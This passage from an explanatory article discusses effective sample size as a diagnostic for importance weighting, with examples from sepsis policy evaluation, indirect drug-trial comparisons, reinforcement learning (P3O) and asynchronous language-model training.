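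The 10% threshold is also too low for Rhee's question. The learned policy's estimated advantage over physicians was 0.0069, on a scale where the outcome might plausibly have a standard deviation of 0.3. An ESS of 93.6 would give the learned policy's value a standard error of 0.031. An ESS of 4,489, which is 10% of the patients, would reduce the standard error to 0.0045, still too large to establish an advantage of 0.0069.

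Rhee instead used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict long-run outcomes under the new policy without importance weights. It estimated an advantage of 0.0069 (p = 0.048), or 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) when the score also penalised early deterioration. The advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291) when Rhee removed the part of the outcome that patients' condition on admission could predict. The low ESS was a sound reason to give up reweighting, but fitted Q-evaluation had its own bias and no comparable warning signal.

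*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a study of language models as advisers on sepsis treatment, reports an ESS of 1.0 among 500 patients for two comparison policies, one random and one learned. Under the learned policy, one patient had a weight of 499.9 when the weights were scaled to average 1, even though the study had capped each decision's factor in the weight at 20. The study's own estimates come from fitted Q-evaluation, so it presents the ESS as context, "not a reliability threshold".

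In simulations, ESS can be compared with an estimate's actual error, which a real hospital could not measure without trying the policy on patients. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) reports both across 50 simulated sepsis datasets of 1,000 patients each. Its method adds information about treatments that the patients did not receive. When that information was exact, ESS averaged 994 and the root-mean-square error was 0.013.

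Companies that run software have more options when ESS is low, because they can change how they collect data and can test a promising policy on live traffic. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends ESS as a routine diagnostic for a system that chooses replies to customers, and warns that a small value makes it hard to know how good a new policy is. Its remedies include changing how the running system chooses replies so that the logs contain a better spread of them, which can raise the ESS of future data.

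### Matching one trial to another

Drug companies often need to compare their product with a competitor's when no trial has tested both. In a matching-adjusted indirect comparison, a company has patient-level records from its own trial but only published averages from the competitor's. It weights each of its patients by an exponential function of characteristics such as age and disease stage, chosen so that the weighted averages equal the published ones. Under guidance from NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, analysts should report the ESS and examine the distribution of the weights, but there is no minimum ESS they must meet.

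ESS matters here partly because the weights are set to make the chosen averages match, so comparing those averages doesn't test the weights. If weighting reduces 300 patients to an ESS of 60, the standard error of a response rate near 50% rises from 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points. Analysts can seldom check the result, because usually nobody learns how the competitor's patients would have responded to the company's drug.

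Thomas and colleagues simulated a related problem, combining a large biased dataset with a small unbiased one. The source was normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the target was normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so they knew the right answer. They estimated the target mean from 200 source observations, using either the true weights or weights from a classifier trained to separate the source sample from 50 target observations. They averaged the results over 100 repetitions, and the intervals should contain the true mean 90% of the time.

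| Method | ESS | Root-mean-square error | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 target observations alone | 50 | 0.129 | 91% |
| True weights | 115 | 0.072 | 89% |
| Classifier weights | 103 | 1.107 | 62% |
| Classifier weights raised to the power 0.75 | 116 | 0.953 | 61% |

With the true weights, the usual formula gives an ESS that is too low. The error of 0.072 is about what 193 target observations would give, and the large-sample variance from the formula's derivation predicts 194. With the classifier's weights, the ESS is almost the same, but the error is 15 times larger and much worse than that from the 50 target observations alone. Flattening the weights raised the ESS above that of the true weights but left most of the error.

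The table's ESS values are averages, so ESS may have been very low in the runs that went wrong. Comparing ESS with the error in each run would be a fairer test of its value as a warning. Thomas and colleagues also corrected the intervals for the extra variance that uneven weights cause. This moved coverage closer to 90% in most cases, but coverage for the intervals from classifier weights remained below 90% because the correction treats the weights as known. Thomas and colleagues advise always reporting ESS with a histogram of the weights.

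### Training on older data

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error, also relies on ESS. Here the source is an older version of the policy and the target is the current one. Researchers can check whether using ESS helps by running the trained policy and measuring its score.

Fakoor, Chaudhari and Smola (2019), in *P3O*, used relative ESS to decide how far to trust old experience. Their algorithm mixes new play with stored play from earlier versions of the policy. Each stored action has a weight, the probability that the current policy would choose it divided by the probability that the older version gave it. For every small batch of stored actions, the algorithm computes the relative ESS and uses it in two ways:

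- It caps the weights at the relative ESS.
- It penalises the current policy for moving away from the older ones, with a strength of 1 minus the relative ESS.

In one training run, relative ESS stayed near 0.85 most of the time. The penalty strength was therefore about 0.15, and the cap lowered the weight of even an action that both policies choose equally often from 1 to 0.85. As in particle filtering, ESS is used here to measure distance rather than to count observations.

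P3O had the highest average score on 27 of 49 Atari games, compared with 13 for the best of three competing algorithms. On two of the games, Fakoor and colleagues compared the ESS-based penalty with penalties of fixed strength. Using no penalty was much worse. A strength of 0.1 was better than 0.5 on Qbert, and the order was roughly reversed on BeamRider. The ESS-based penalty did clearly better than the fixed ones on BeamRider and somewhat better on Qbert. This is evidence that adjusting the penalty automatically saves tuning, but it comes from only two games and does not isolate the effect of the cap.

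The problem is larger in training large language models. To keep expensive processors busy, developers have one group of processors generate answers to training problems while another updates the model, so the answers come from a version several updates old. The weight of an answer is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens (words or pieces of words), so small differences accumulate. Suppose the log ratios for 2,000 tokens are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The log weight then has a variance of 0.2, and the population relative ESS is exp(−0.2) = 0.82. If the standard deviation per token is 0.05, the variance is 5 and the relative ESS is 0.007.

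In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on answers generated up to 10 or 12 updates earlier. In failed runs, relative ESS collapsed first, then the gap between the old and current models grew suddenly and accuracy dropped. Capping the weights or discarding answers with extreme weights sometimes delayed the failure but did not reliably prevent it.

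Their method has no fixed threshold. It multiplies the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by

√(relative ESS of the batch / relative ESS with fresh data)

The square root comes from a rule of thumb for adjusting the learning rate when the batch size changes, with ESS in place of the batch size. Huang and colleagues cap the weights at 8 when they compute the update, but they calculate ESS from the uncapped weights so that capping does not hide a low ESS. The reference value is necessary because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model differ slightly in their arithmetic. Even with fresh data, relative ESS was only 0.55 on tasks in which the model used external tools, compared with 1 for competition mathematics. A fixed cut-off of 0.6 would have rejected every typical batch from the tool-use tasks, including fresh ones.

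The method also subtracts a baseline from the rewards, chosen to minimise the variance of the weighted update. With both parts in place, training on old answers matched training on fresh ones and used less computing time:

| Task | Accuracy, fresh answers | Accuracy, old answers with the method | GPU-hours, fresh | GPU-hours, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
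| Arithmetic puzzles (Countdown) | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| Mathematics with tools (AIME 2025) | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

On MATH-500, Huang and colleagues tested scaling the learning rate by ESS and using the baseline, separately and together. Each improved stability and accuracy over capping the weights alone, and the combination worked best.

A fixed learning rate a tenth as large reduced the risk of collapse and kept ESS at a similar level to the full method's, but the model learned more slowly and finished with lower accuracy. A high ESS therefore did not mean that training was going well. High ESS is also partly a result of stability, since smaller updates keep the current model close to the one that generated the answers. The comparison does not show how much of the full method's advantage came from ESS, because that method also included the baseline, and a fixed rate between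 the two might have done better than either.
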